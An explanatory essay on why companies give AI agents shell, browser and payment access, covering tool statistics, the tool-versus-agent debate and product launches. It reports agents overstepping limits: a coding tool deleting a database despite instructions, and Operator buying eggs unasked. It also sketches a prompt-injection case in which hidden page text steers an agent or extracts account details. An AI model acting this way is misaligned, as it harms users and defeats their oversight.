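# Commercial pressure to give AI agents shell, browser and payment access

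## What do shell, browser and payment access let an AI agent do?

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions itself, such as running a program, filling in a web form or paying for an order. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. Because the model can only produce text, it acts through a harness, the software around it that gives it tools, memory and rules for using them. The model writes a request in an agreed format, for example to open a web page or run a command. The harness carries out the request and returns the result as text, which the model uses to write its next request. This loop can run for two steps or for several hundred.

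In *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) observed that most consumer-facing AI had so far supported decisions and left the action to the user. A system that gives information or plans but leaves every action to a person is usually called tool AI, as opposed to agent AI. Companies now sell agents too, and much of what those products can do comes from three forms of access. Shell access lets an agent run commands and programs on a computer. Browser access lets it read and operate websites, often inside the user's logged-in accounts. Payment access lets it start or complete a purchase or transfer with the user's money.

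### One request through four products

A customer in Britain might ask an AI agent to "find a cheaper broadband contract and switch me". The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) describes a similar hypothetical agent, which looks for better deals on utilities, insurance and broadband and then changes provider for its user. British rules make switching easy. According to *Switching broadband provider*, a customer guide from the telecoms regulator Ofcom, the customer contacts only the new provider, which asks for an address, the name of the current provider and the services to move, and then manages the switch. The current provider sends details of any charges, and the customer decides whether to go ahead.

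A product that only answers questions can explain all this and list some offers. It can warn about early termination charges, but it doesn't know whether this customer would owe any. Its mistakes usually do little harm. If it quotes a price that expired last month, the customer finds out on the provider's website before signing anything. People can still sign a bad contract on its advice, but they have at least had the terms on screen and accepted them themselves.

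The same model can give much better advice if it has a shell on the customer's own computer. It can find old bills in the downloads folder, extract the monthly price and contract end date, measure the connection speed every hour for a week, and write a small program to calculate what each offer would cost over its full term. Some shell commands also make changes that can't be undone, such as deleting a file that has no backup or sending a file to another computer. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes how an AI coding tool deleted an entire database despite an instruction not to modify the code.

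The usual protection is a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and accounts a program can reach. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) describes a similar setup, in which the agent ran commands on its own virtual computer with limited network access. If the broadband agent works on copies of the bills inside a sandbox, it cannot damage the originals. However, it also cannot read a bill that the customer forgot to copy.

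A browser agent with the customer's logins can do most of the switch itself. It can open the account with the current provider, find the end date and exit charge, and fill in the new provider's order form. The only pause in the process is the current provider's notice of charges, which gives a person a chance to reconsider. If the notice arrives by email, an agent with access to the inbox can open it and carry on.

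After that, the switch is harder to reverse. No single command can undo it, though the consequences are not catastrophic. Ofcom says the customer has 14 calendar days to cancel and may still owe money for installation and for the service used so far. The old service does not come back automatically. An email address that came with the old broadband may stop working, and a TV package from the old provider may need to be cancelled separately.

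Browsing also exposes the agent to prompt injection, which is text planted in a web page, file or message that an AI system wrongly treats as an instruction. A comparison site could contain invisible text telling any visiting agent to choose a certain provider or paste the customer's account details into a form. OpenAI warned in its launch post that hidden text could lead an agent to leak private data or act on a site where the user has logged in. According to *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, an agent is more likely to encounter planted instructions when it reads the open web, and it can carry them out only if it has tools to act.

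Companies deal with part of this through permission prompts, which are requests that the user approve an action before the agent takes it. OpenAI trained its 2025 agent to ask before making a purchase, and required users to supervise while it sent email. But users who face many prompts tire and approve too readily. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems that also examines five commercial agents, found that the commercial products tended to offer automated checks by another AI component as the only alternative to constant requests, and that users could not always control these checks.

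Payment access lets an agent complete an order without the customer. A browser agent without it has to stop if the new provider's order form asks for a card. But a logged-in browser with a saved card already gives the agent payment access. Operator, an earlier browser agent from OpenAI, showed this in 2025. In a newspaper test cited by Stix and colleagues, it made a purchase even though the user had told it only to find the cheapest option and OpenAI had trained it to ask first. According to the headline, it spent $31 on a dozen eggs.

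Newer payment products build user approval into the payment itself. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet That Allows AI Agents To Pay For You* (2026) describes one example. The user sees the items, the total and the chosen card, then approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint check. The payment network then issues a token with its own card number, so neither the shop nor the agent sees the real one. OpenAI expects users later to approve whole classes of purchase in advance, within spending caps or time limits. Customers keep their card protections and can still dispute a charge for faulty goods. These protections help less with a broadband switch, because a refund from the new provider does not restore the old contract or cancel its exit charge.

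### Affordances, permissions and the action space

Stix and colleagues distinguish an AI system's affordances from its permissions. Affordances are the resources and opportunities in its environment that it can use to affect the world, such as an email account or a terminal (the window for typing shell commands). Permissions are the authorizations to use its capabilities through those affordances. They give the example of a social media site, where a system may have the technical access to read posts but lack permission to publish any. A system may also have permission to publish but no access to the site, in which case it can't use that permission until someone provides access.

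For the broadband customer, the login to the provider's account is an affordance, and "read the account pages, submit no forms" is a permission. Permissions can greatly expand or limit what an agent can do with the same tools. *Agentao* (2026) describes a harness with a read-only mode for reading and searching, and a "workspace-write" mode that allows controlled file edits, asks the user before broad shell or network actions, and blocks destructive commands. Its full-access mode allows ordinary actions but still checks high-risk ones.

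An AI system's action space is the set of all actions it can take with the access it has. Stein treats this as separate from how independently the system works and how well it plans. An agent that asks before every step can have the same action space as one that runs unattended overnight, if they have the same tools.

NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, the US standards agency's 2025 write-up of a workshop of about 140 experts, sorts agents by whether they can only read, write within constraints or write freely, and by whether they work among trusted or untrusted material. A coding agent in a trusted repository can write freely in fairly safe surroundings. A browser agent has constrained write access among pages that anyone may have written. An agent that operates a whole computer combines free write access with untrusted material, which seems the worst combination. The workshop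 also raised the question of whether anyone can reverse an action afterwards, which comes up repeatedly in the broadband case.

Interface restriction means making a system safer by limiting the actions available to it, whatever the underlying model could do. A developer can restrict affordances (by providing no shell) or permissions (by providing a shell that cannot delete files).

### Narrow tools and general tools

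How much a restriction achieves depends heavily on the kind of tool that remains. A narrow tool performs one function in a constrained setting, such as Stein's example of a tool from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase that sends cryptocurrency. A general tool, such as browser control or the ability to run arbitrary code, lets an agent act in an unconstrained setting.

Many agents get tools of both kinds through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Stein collected 177,436 public MCP tools, in a period when tools that act on the outside world rose from 27% to 65% of use. General tools made up only 14% of the collection but 45% of the downloads. These shares are rough because a language model assigned the labels, human checkers agreed with it on generality 72% of the time, and downloads probably reflect what developers try out more than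 what runs in daily use. Still, a gap that large suggests that developers choose general tools far more often than the number of such tools would imply.

If A(t) is the set of actions that a tool t makes possible, then an agent whose harness allows a list of narrow tools has an action space of roughly A(t₁) ∪ A(t₂) ∪ … ∪ A(tₙ). This is approximate because tools in combination can achieve things that none achieves alone. Someone reading the list can see roughly where the limits lie, and adding or removing a narrow tool changes the action space only a little.

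A narrow tool accepts a few fixed inputs, such as an amount and a recipient, while a shell accepts any command that the computer can run, including commands that write new programs or install other people's. An agent with a shell can therefore do anything that a program on that machine can do with the files, network connections and passwords it can access. Many narrow tools simply call an online service, and a program can call the same service directly if it has the key. Removing such a tool doesn't limit an agent that still has a shell and the key. For example, if a company removes the "send email" tool but leaves the mail password on the disk, the agent can still send email with one command.

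Stein gives the example of ChatGPT, which can get into a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, through a browser that has the user's login, or through code execution with the right access token. Withholding the Drive tool leaves the other two routes open. One general tool can thus replace thousands of narrow ones, so once a list of allowed tools includes a shell, the list no longer limits what the agent can do. A browser has much the same effect for any website where the user has an account.

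Developers can still limit what an agent does with a shell, but they have to do it through the sandbox around the shell and the passwords and network connections they allow into it. The NIST write-up notes that developers often constrain "otherwise plausibly unlimited tools like code execution" in this way. *AC4A* (2026), which proposes an access-control system for agents, likewise treats control over which resources an agent can reach as a prerequisite for the rest of agent security.

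### The case for withholding access

The argument for restricting an agent's interfaces is that a model's errors or bad aims can do harm only through the access the model has. In Stein's version, the language model determines an agent's tendency to misbehave, and the tools determine whether that tendency turns into harmful actions. A developer can therefore reduce the danger by removing access, without first identifying or correcting the model's aims.

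Stix and colleagues rely on access because researchers have not agreed on which capabilities and tendencies would let an AI system escape human control, what those capabilities consist of, or at what level they become dangerous. A company or customer, however, can inspect and change a system's access today. Eric Drexler's comprehensive AI services framework, which describes advanced AI as many task-bounded services instead of one general agent, also depends on keeping systems bounded, as does the idea of building only tool AI. Limiting access leaves a gap even in principle because, as Stein notes, a system with no tools to act can still deceive its user, who can act.

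The Playbook recommends asking whether the task needs each affordance. If it does, the Playbook recommends considering every action the affordance could enable and what might go wrong, then limiting it through permissions. Even an affordance that looks innocent can enable risky actions. For example, a system that can create cloud accounts and manage their credentials can allocate computing resources to itself or raise its own privileges. The Playbook also recommends least privilege, which means granting only the permissions the task requires, and weighing the loss of oversight before granting more. A system with permission to run arbitrary code on a machine, for instance, can do so without its user knowing.

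An agent handling broadband needs to read only one account page, some price lists and one order form, so under this advice it would not get the whole inbox or a shell with network access. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) similarly says that an add-on skill for weather should not require access to private emails, and one for spreadsheets should not require an unrestricted shell.

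The instruction to consider every action is easy to follow for a tool that sends one kind of payment, because little can go wrong beyond the amount, recipient or timing. Nobody can list everything that could go wrong with a shell. In practice, following the advice there means running the agent in a sandbox and giving it very few passwords, which still helps a good deal.

Stix and colleagues expect limits on what an AI system can do to become less effective over time. Much more advanced systems might persuade people to grant them wider access, or find unforeseen ways around the limits. Even without such advances, the limits make systems less useful, and the researchers expect economic and strategic incentives for broad access to grow as systems improve.

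## Why would a system that acts outcompete one that only advises?

People debated whether advanced AI should act or only advise long before companies sold AI agents. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI, partly because its staff assumed a powerful AI would be an agent and had published almost nothing on building a tool instead.

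### Karnofsky's tool mode

Karnofsky described two programs, an agent and a tool, that both start by calculating which action A would maximize some parameter P, given an existing data set D. The agent then executes A, while the tool shows the user A, its likely consequences, and other actions that scored well.

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and shows the best one. The driver decides whether to take it: "If I don't like the route, for whatever reason, I can change some parameters". He saw no reason to expect trickery from such a program, because neither step instructs it to maximize anything in the world. In the broadband case, a system in tool mode would rank the offers and show their full costs, and the customer would fill in the order form.

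He expected tools to be "our default picture of how AGI will work", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means an AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. Practically all existing software could run as a tool. Even Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could list its candidate answers with a score for each. He also suspected, though not with high confidence, that intelligence itself involves listing possible actions and scoring them before executing any. A programmer who can separate those steps from execution in the code can leave execution out.

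But if execution is a separate step, another programmer can easily add it back. A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of this part of the essay, pointed out that anyone with the technology for a general tool could also build a general agent, and that demand for agents would be no lower than it already was. A systems administrator who commented on the original said they routinely wrote programs to answer a question at work, waited until the answers were reliable, then let the programs act with as little human input as possible. They added that learning to do this safely had taken long experience and many errors, and that surprises still happened.

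Karnofsky himself allowed for some of this. In reply to the objection that a tool would need to gather data, he suggested giving it a fixed set of safe, simple actions for this, and letting it skip particular steps of human review once those steps had proved to work as intended. This is sensible, but a company that does it often enough ends up with an agent. *Tools want to become agents* adds that when a user asks a powerful tool for the best plan, the AI itself is an especially effective resource to use in that plan. The best plan may therefore involve running the tool as an agent.

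Karnofsky considered a race between AI teams seeking power, and his argument hardly touches on ordinary commercial competition. He thought anyone who released an agent to win that race would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of "shortsighted greed", and he proposed security measures to stop such people. A company that lets its shopping assistant place orders is doing something much more mundane, and its customers may well have asked for it.

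### The human step as a speed limit

Gwern, an independent writer on AI, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AI systems that only advise would lose to ones that act in an open market, even if the advisory systems were safer. One reason given is that advice is only a substitute for what people want. A driver wants to be at the destination, preferably without driving, and good directions are the next best thing. Gwern also argues that the person who checks and carries out the advice limits the speed of the whole process.

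The limit follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. Let h be the share of the original time that the human step takes, and let s be the factor by which a machine speeds up everything else. Then:

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Suppose a job takes 100 minutes, and a person must spend 10 of them reading and approving the result, so the human share of the time, h, is 0.1. If a machine does the other 90 minutes of work 20 times faster, the job takes 14.5 minutes. That is about 6.9 times faster, and the person's 10 minutes are now more than two thirds of the total. Further increases in machine speed help less and less, because even an instantaneous machine would leave those 10 minutes, limiting the speed-up to 10. If the machine also does the reading and approving 20 times faster, the job takes 5 minutes and the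 speed-up is 20.

The advantage of removing the person, as a ratio of the two speeds, works out at 1 + h(s − 1). It therefore grows in proportion to the speed of the machine. With h = 0.1:

| Machine's speed-up on its part (s) | Speed-up with the human step | Speed-up if the machine does everything | Advantage of removing the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 2 | 1.1 times |
| 20 | 6.9 | 20 | 2.9 times |
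| 100 | 9.2 | 100 | 10.9 times |

When the machine is twice as fast as a person, a company that keeps its reviewer gives up about a tenth of the possible speed, and might accept that loss in order to catch mistakes. At 100 times the speed, the same reviewer makes the company about eleven times slower than a rival without one, though the review is no more valuable than before. Gwern therefore expects the pressure to increase as AI improves, until a firm might replace a person with a system that is much faster or cheaper but worse in other respects.

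Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, better software can at most double the firm's trading speed, and its competitors would take the profit. Gwern is therefore unsurprised that when software at the trading firm Knight Capital malfunctioned, losses mounted before people could work out the problem and intervene.

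The calculation combines two jobs that the person does in tool mode, checking the advice and carrying it out. An agent that asks for approval before it acts removes only the second. Suppose that in the example above the person spends 8 of the 10 minutes typing and clicking, and 2 checking. If the machine does the typing and clicking 20 times faster, the whole job takes 6.9 minutes, a speed-up of about 14.5. So a product that acts but asks first can achieve much of the speed gain over a product that only advises. At 100 times the speed, however, the 2 minutes of checking again take up most of the total time.

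Amdahl's law also measures elapsed time, which many customers care little about. For consumers, I would guess that saved effort explains more of the appeal of agents than saved time. Someone who changes broadband provider every two years doesn't mind if the switch waits until the evening, but does mind having to find the old contract, compare the offers and type the same address into another form.

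Gwern accepts that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow the shift to agents, but expects buyers to prefer agents unless they are considerably worse than systems that only advise.

### Better answers through action

Gwern also argues that an AI that can act will give better advice than one built only to advise, and considers this the more important point. Gwern uses "action" broadly, to include choosing which part of an input to focus on, how long to keep computing, which examples to learn from and which experiment to run next.

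A standard toy problem shows how much such choices can help. A learner must locate a hidden boundary on a line, where every point to the left is labeled "no" and every point to the right is labeled "yes". If it receives labels for random points, it needs on the order of 1/ε labels to locate the boundary within an error of ε. If it chooses the points, it can request the label of the midpoint of the remaining interval and halve the interval each time, so it needs only on the order of log(1/ε) labels. For an error of one in a thousand, that is roughly 10 labels instead of roughly 1,000. Real problems are rarely this simple, but the same principle lets an adaptive medical trial stop early once the answer is clear.

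Gwern uses the Go program AlphaGo as an example of learning from action. Its developers first trained it to predict moves in recorded human games, which brought it to professional level. It became superhuman only after it played against itself and reached positions that never occurred in those records. Programs trained only on human games can respond badly to some very poor strategies because no one in the data used them. An adviser that has only seen routine cases may have similar gaps.

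Gwern backs this up with a short argument about sets. An agent can always choose to do nothing except communicate, in which case it behaves like a tool. Everything a tool can do is therefore also open to an agent. If T is the set of strategies available to a tool, A the larger set available to an agent, and V(π) the value of the results of strategy π, then:

max V(π) over A ≥ max V(π) over T

So the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, and better wherever some action helps. Gwern says this holds if the agent has enough data to learn to stop acting where action is useless and, where action is useful, a time horizon long enough for the benefits to outweigh the losses from exploring.

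The inequality is correct, but it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, and developers have only the systems their training produced. Gwern acknowledges that agents are harder to build, can need much more computation to train, and sometimes need more data. The result also depends on what V counts. If V counts only completed tasks, an agent that completes more of them scores higher than the tool even if it occasionally empties a bank account. Counting those losses too makes Gwern's first condition much harder to meet, because the agent has to learn when not to act from disasters that are rare in its training data.

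Much of Gwern's list also has little to do with shell, browser or payment access. A model can select its training examples or think longer about a hard question without affecting the outside world, though looking things up and running tests do require some access. In the broadband case, advice improves if the AI can read the exit charge on the customer's account page or use a shell to measure the connection speed, but not if it can pay. The intelligence argument therefore supports read access and a sandboxed shell, both of which might fit within Karnofsky's fixed set of safe actions, while the case for payment access rests on convenience and speed. In practice, read access is hard to separate from payment access, because a logged-in browser that can read the account page can usually submit forms as well.

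Gwern raises a different problem for tool mode, which is that displaying advice can be a way of acting. YouTube replaced a system that predicted which video a viewer would watch next with one trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the results of its choices. The lead researcher called it the site's largest single launch improvement in two years, and said it could "lead the users toward a different state" instead of recommending familiar material. Like the old system, the new one looks like a tool because it only displays suggestions and leaves the click to the viewer, but its developers trained it on its effects on people, which is what Karnofsky thought a tool would lack. Gwern suspects the same of Google Maps, because Google presumably tests variations on users and keeps those that increase use.

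### Where the intelligence comes from

The computer scientist Boaz Barak disputes the link between agency and intelligence. In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023), he compares a large language model to a forklift, which has no goals but lets its driver lift more than a champion weightlifter can. Similarly, a model trained to predict the next piece of text can supply intelligence to a person or another AI system that uses it.

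Barak's main evidence is that developers use most of their computing power to train the model to predict text from a fixed collection, and comparatively little to turn the result into a chatbot or an agent. In a comment under the post, he put the text-prediction share at 99.9% for a hypothetical stock-trading agent built on GPT-4. He also argued that training on this scale, which can involve trillions of small adjustments, would be impossible if the model had to take an action and wait for a reward each time. In his view, tools and agents specialise. The static model does most of the intellectual work, and a thin layer on top turns it into an agent.

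This is a good reply to the claim that a system must learn by acting to become intelligent. The 99.9% figure looks like a rough illustration, and a developer that spends more on reinforcement learning would lower it, but language models did gain a lot of general ability from text written by people. Gwern's AlphaGo example fits less well here, because a Go program can easily play millions of games against itself, and the winner of each game is clear immediately.

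Barak says his objection does not address the economic argument. He does not dispute that agents are useful, or claim that tools alone could deliver the same economic benefits. His objection also does not cover actions at the time of use. However much a model has learned from text, it still needs someone to give it a particular customer's exit charge or let it look the charge up.

His picture also makes tool mode look less commercially stable. If nearly all the cost and intelligence are in the predictive model, a company that already sells the model's advice can turn the model into an agent fairly cheaply, and so can anyone else with access to it. A commenter on the post made this point, citing AutoGPT, an early program that ran a language model in a loop to pursue goals, and added that competition pushes developers to build agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If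 Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise says AI companies make their systems agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. Neither source offers much evidence of demand for agents, though the reasoning seems sound.

### When a human check costs little

Some results are much easier to check than to produce. A school timetable may take hours to make, but a computer or a teacher can quickly confirm that no class has two lessons at once. Gwern, drawing on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, mentions such problems, along with cases where people can check a random sample of the answers but not all of them.

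Suppose a person takes two hours to find and order a new broadband contract, including one minute to check a final page with the price, contract length and exit charge. If an agent does everything except the check 20 times faster, the whole job takes about 7 minutes with the check and 6 without it. Few customers would change products to save that minute. If the agent were 1,000 times faster, the check would make the job about nine times slower, but the customer would still lose only a minute, while a trading firm delayed that long would lose the trade. A seller can therefore learn very little from the ratio in Amdahl's law without working out how much the particular business loses from the delay.

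The calculation changes when one person checks the work of many agents. The law assumes that the machine waits during the human step, but a reviewer can read one result while the machine prepares the next. This removes the waiting, but the reviewer's time still limits output. At one minute per order, a person can approve 60 orders an hour, however many agents produce them. According to Gwern, the US Air Force found it extremely hard to recruit and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and there were signs that operational pressure was turning their oversight into a formality.

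A quick check is also useless if it misses the mistakes. The final page of a broadband order won't show that the customer's email address disappears with the old contract. Gwern cites the researcher Stuart Armstrong's point that a tool's summary may leave out an important downside or make the plan look as attractive as possible. When OpenAI used human ratings to train its language models, raters easily approved answers that were fluent but wrong, outside their own knowledge, or slow to verify. People also check a system less as they come to trust it, and they lose the skill to do so, much as drivers do when they follow satellite navigation.

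Chess shows how the value of human judgement can change over time. In "advanced chess", a person plays with the help of a program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players who weren't even grandmasters left most of the play to their programs but still won games by choosing well among the suggested moves. Gwern writes that from around 2007, victories increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick. So for several years, the person and the program together were better than the program alone, and removing the person too early would have lost games.

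Gwern makes a similar claim about airliners, arguing that human error now causes the overwhelming majority of accidents. This is less convincing, because accident figures leave out the crashes that pilots prevented, and pilots tend to take over when conditions are already difficult. Most tasks that people might give an AI agent are also less suitable for full automation than chess, which has fixed rules and a clear winner. Human approval seems most worth keeping for actions that are infrequent, serious if wrong and simple to describe, such as signing a contract or paying a new recipient. It works badly when a user has to approve 300 shell commands in a row and doesn't understand most of them.

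### Tool World and Agent World

The arguments so far say little about the size of the economic prize. Tobias Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report from the research organisation RAND, estimated it by comparing two deliberately extreme futures. In Tool World, AI only makes human workers and researchers more productive. In Agent World, AI systems can replace them and multiply. With Y for output, K for physical capital, A for the level of technology and L for human workers, production in the two worlds is:

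Tool World: Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1−α)

Agent World: Y = K^α × (A × (L + ωN))^(1−α)

Here N is the number of AI agents, ω is how much work one agent does relative to one person, and α, the weight of capital in production, is 0.35. In Tool World, the workforce grows only as fast as the population. In Agent World, N grows with investment in computing hardware, whose price is assumed to fall by 15% a year until it reaches a floor. Agents there can begin to replicate faster at some point from 2026 to 2030, as computing costs fall.

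Research follows the same pattern. New ideas raise A whether AI systems are tools or agents, but they become harder to find as knowledge accumulates. Tools make each human researcher between 10% and 90% more productive, while agents add to the number of researchers.

Many of these quantities are uncertain, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times for 2025 to 2045, drawing their values from wide ranges. Average growth was 2.0% a year in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World, compared with 1.8% in a baseline without AI. The mean gap was 3.8 percentage points a year, and the median was 2.6. By 2045, Agent World's GDP was on average about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's, although the report's summary also gives a figure of three times.

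A few explosive runs raise that average a lot, and in some of them Agent World ended up several orders of magnitude larger. An economy that grew at Agent World's median rate of 4.6% for 20 years would be only about 1.65 times as large as one that grew at 2.0%. This would still be an enormous gain, but less than half the headline figure.

Tool World came out ahead in about 2% of runs, by roughly 0.1 percentage points a year. This happened when agents were inefficient and short of computing power. It may be partly because, in the equations, AI tools boost human researchers only in Tool World. A real economy with a few poor agents could also keep using the tools, as Gwern's argument about sets would suggest.

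The model can't settle whether agents are better than tools, because its assumptions largely determine the answer. Sytsma acknowledges that the result is unsurprising, since he defined Tool World as limited by the human population and removed that limit in Agent World. He also assumes that agents can substitute perfectly for people and that each agent is worth at least one average worker, though he notes that existing systems may be worth less. Studies of current AI suggest that people and AI complement each other. If that remains true, human labour would limit growth in Agent World too, and the gap between the two worlds would be considerably smaller.

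Sytsma also assumes that developers have solved safety and control problems and that the economy adjusts without disruption. His figures are best read as a rough upper estimate of the incentive to build agents, assuming the agents work. He calculated that the safety and other unmodelled benefits of Tool World would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times one year's GDP, depending on society's aversion to risk, to make up for the growth lost through 2045. He considers this a fairly low bar if the alternative carries a real risk of catastrophe.

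That comparison applies to a society choosing between two futures, which is not a choice any company faces. The model doesn't include competing firms or countries. A company that withholds access to reduce a small risk of catastrophe loses sales, while most of the benefit goes to everyone else. Companies could therefore have a strong commercial incentive to build agents even where society would do better with tools.

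## How far has access widened, and who asked for it?

If the arguments about speed and profit are right, sellers will give AI systems more ways to act as the models improve. Access has widened quickly, at least since November 2024, when developers began to publish tools for the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Stein counted about 4,900 public MCP tools in January 2025 and 177,000 in February 2026. Over the same period, monthly downloads of the servers that contain them rose from about 80,000 to 14 million.

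### Which tools developers install

To build the collection, Stein searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for self-described MCP servers with at least one star (a user's bookmark). Stein added more from Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, then removed duplicates, documentation and unrelated code, which cut the list from 73,338 candidates to 19,388 servers.

A language model sorted the tools into three classes. Perception tools read data, for example by searching for tickets. Reasoning tools analyse it. Action tools change something outside the agent, such as a file or a calendar. Human experts labelled a sample without seeing the model's answers and agreed with them 81% of the time, so these classes are somewhat more reliable than the split between narrow and general tools.

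Just over half of the published tools only read data, and 36% take actions. But developers mostly install the ones that take actions. The earlier figure for the use of action tools, which rose from 27% to 65%, measures their share of downloads from the main public registries for JavaScript and Python packages. Among servers from registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%, so hobbyists can't account for the change.

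The growth came at first mainly from tools for particular programs, and later from general tools that control a browser or a whole computer, such as Microsoft's Playwright server for operating web pages. General tools of all kinds grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of general-purpose server downloads involved some ability to act. By contrast, 95% of downloaded perception tools worked only in a constrained setting, such as one company's database.

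Most of this activity comes from programmers equipping agents to write software. Software and other IT work accounts for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads, while business, finance and customer service account for 18% of the tools and 5% of downloads. Payment tools are still a small part of the collection, though Stein found that the number of servers able to make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

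Agents also help build the tools. The share of new servers with signs of AI help in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, accounted for about 69% of the AI-assisted servers. Stein looked for credits to AI tools in each project's history, configuration files for coding agents, and bot accounts. This method misses many AI-assisted projects. In a sample of 197 projects, a commercial detector flagged the introductory text of 85 as AI-written, and Stein's method caught only 24 of those. Some of the rise could also come from newer coding agents labelling their own work more consistently. Even so, a shortage of programmers' time now limits the supply of tools much less than it did.

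The study's biggest weakness is its reliance on downloads. Installing a browser server on a new virtual machine adds one download, whether or not the agent ever opens a page. The study also counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server, so if an agent uses only one of a server's twenty tools, the other nineteen still count. The data omit private tools and the ready-made connectors that people switch on inside products such as Claude, so they provide little information about ordinary consumers.

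On the JavaScript registry, 13 servers account for 79% of downloads, so one popular product or one mistaken label could shift the trend. For servers created before October 2025, Stein used the tool list from that month and did not track earlier changes. If some servers started with reading tools and added action tools later, the early share of action tools is too high and the true rise was steeper.

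The general direction seems well supported, but the 65% figure doesn't measure what share of agents' work consists of actions or how closely people supervise agents. Stein cites a survey of organisations using agents, in which 68% restricted them, typically to no more than ten steps before a person intervened.

### Product launches since 2023

The consumer products widened in the same direction, mostly from reading and running code on the seller's computers towards acting on the user's own.

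- 2023: OpenAI added plugins to ChatGPT, which let it call outside services, and a tool for running code. Until then it had worked only with its training data and whatever the user typed or pasted in.
- January 2025: OpenAI released its browser agent Operator. Anthropic had moved first, with a test version of computer control for developers in October 2024.
- July 2025: OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, with a browser and a terminal on a virtual computer. OpenAI said that Operator had been unable to do deep analysis or write detailed reports, and that its separate research product, deep research, could not operate websites or read pages behind a login.
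- June 2026: Microsoft introduced Scout, an agent that works continuously in programs such as Teams and Outlook. Thurrott's *Build 2026* (2026) called it very similar to Gemini Spark, which Google already offered to US subscribers on its Ultra plan.
- July 2026: OpenAI released ChatGPT Work, which can use local files, desktop programs and a built-in browser. Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026) recalled that automated tasks in OpenAI's earlier browser, Atlas, tended to stop after a few minutes. OpenAI said the new agent could stay with a project for hours. Anthropic had a competing product, Cowork.
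- August 2026: Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described a planned agent that would work "24/7 on your behalf", as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune. Later that month, The Next Web's *Meta plans to launch its OpenClaw rival within weeks* (2026) described plans for a consumer agent with the internal name Hatch.

Agents also became available to more people. OpenAI first offered ChatGPT agent only on paid plans, with 40 messages a month for most subscribers. A year later, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), the desktop version of ChatGPT Work was available on every plan, including the free one.

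In explaining the 2025 launch, OpenAI also said that many of the requests people gave to Operator were better suited to deep research. These users had chosen a browser agent for work that mostly needed reading and analysis. OpenAI combined both products' abilities in one agent, though it could have sent such requests to deep research, which had less access. It acknowledged that the wider set of tools and users raised the overall risk. Combining the products was practical because research sometimes needs a page behind a login, and switching products partway through a task is annoying. But it also gave people who wanted a better report a system that could submit forms.

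The dates alone don't show why any company widened access. Someone published an unofficial MCP server for Google Calendar in December 2024. Stein notes that Anthropic added a calendar tool to its own product in April 2025 and OpenAI did so in August. OpenAI may have copied Anthropic, or both may have seen that developers were using the unofficial server, but a calendar is such an obvious tool for an assistant that both companies would probably have added one anyway.

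At least three motives could produce the same sequence of launches. Companies may widen access because paying customers get more useful work out of the product, because users ask for it, or because a rival already offers it. The quality of the evidence varies a good deal between these motives.

### Usefulness to paying customers

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works with folders and terminals. OpenAI said in July 2026 that more than 5 million people used it every week, and that more than 1 million used it for work outside software development. Many people were therefore using a programmers' tool for other work before OpenAI repackaged the technology as ChatGPT Work. They probably would not have done so if an ordinary chatbot had worked as well.

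These figures are decent evidence of usefulness, but they are OpenAI's own, from a launch announcement. They don't show which jobs people gave Codex, how often it succeeded, or how many users paid. They also don't separate the value of access from the value of the model, because Codex users got both.

OpenAI's success stories have the same problem. OpenAI said its finance team had cut the month-end close and forecasting from days to hours by having ChatGPT Work find the source data, move it into spreadsheets and reconcile it. A marketing executive at the software company Zapier said ChatGPT Work had traced customer contacts across several systems and revealed "seven figures in potential sales". Both jobs plausibly need access to company files, though mostly to read them. The potential sales may never happen, and OpenAI chose which customers to quote.

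A better test would sell the same model at the same price to two comparable groups of customers, allow it to act for only one group, and compare how many in each kept paying. The launch announcement contains no such comparison. The size of the subscription is also weak evidence of demand for agents, because a ChatGPT plan combines chat, research and agents.

The Next Web reported that Meta had considered charging up to $199.99 a month for its agent, compared with $7.99 for its chatbot. Few customers may be willing to pay that much, and an agent that works all day costs more to run than a chatbot, but the gap suggests that Meta thought of permission to act as a premium feature. Mann reports in *Meta Is Building an AI Agent Called ‘Hatch’* that Zuckerberg was pressing at the time for products that would earn a return on the company's huge AI investments.

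### OpenClaw and the demand for broad access

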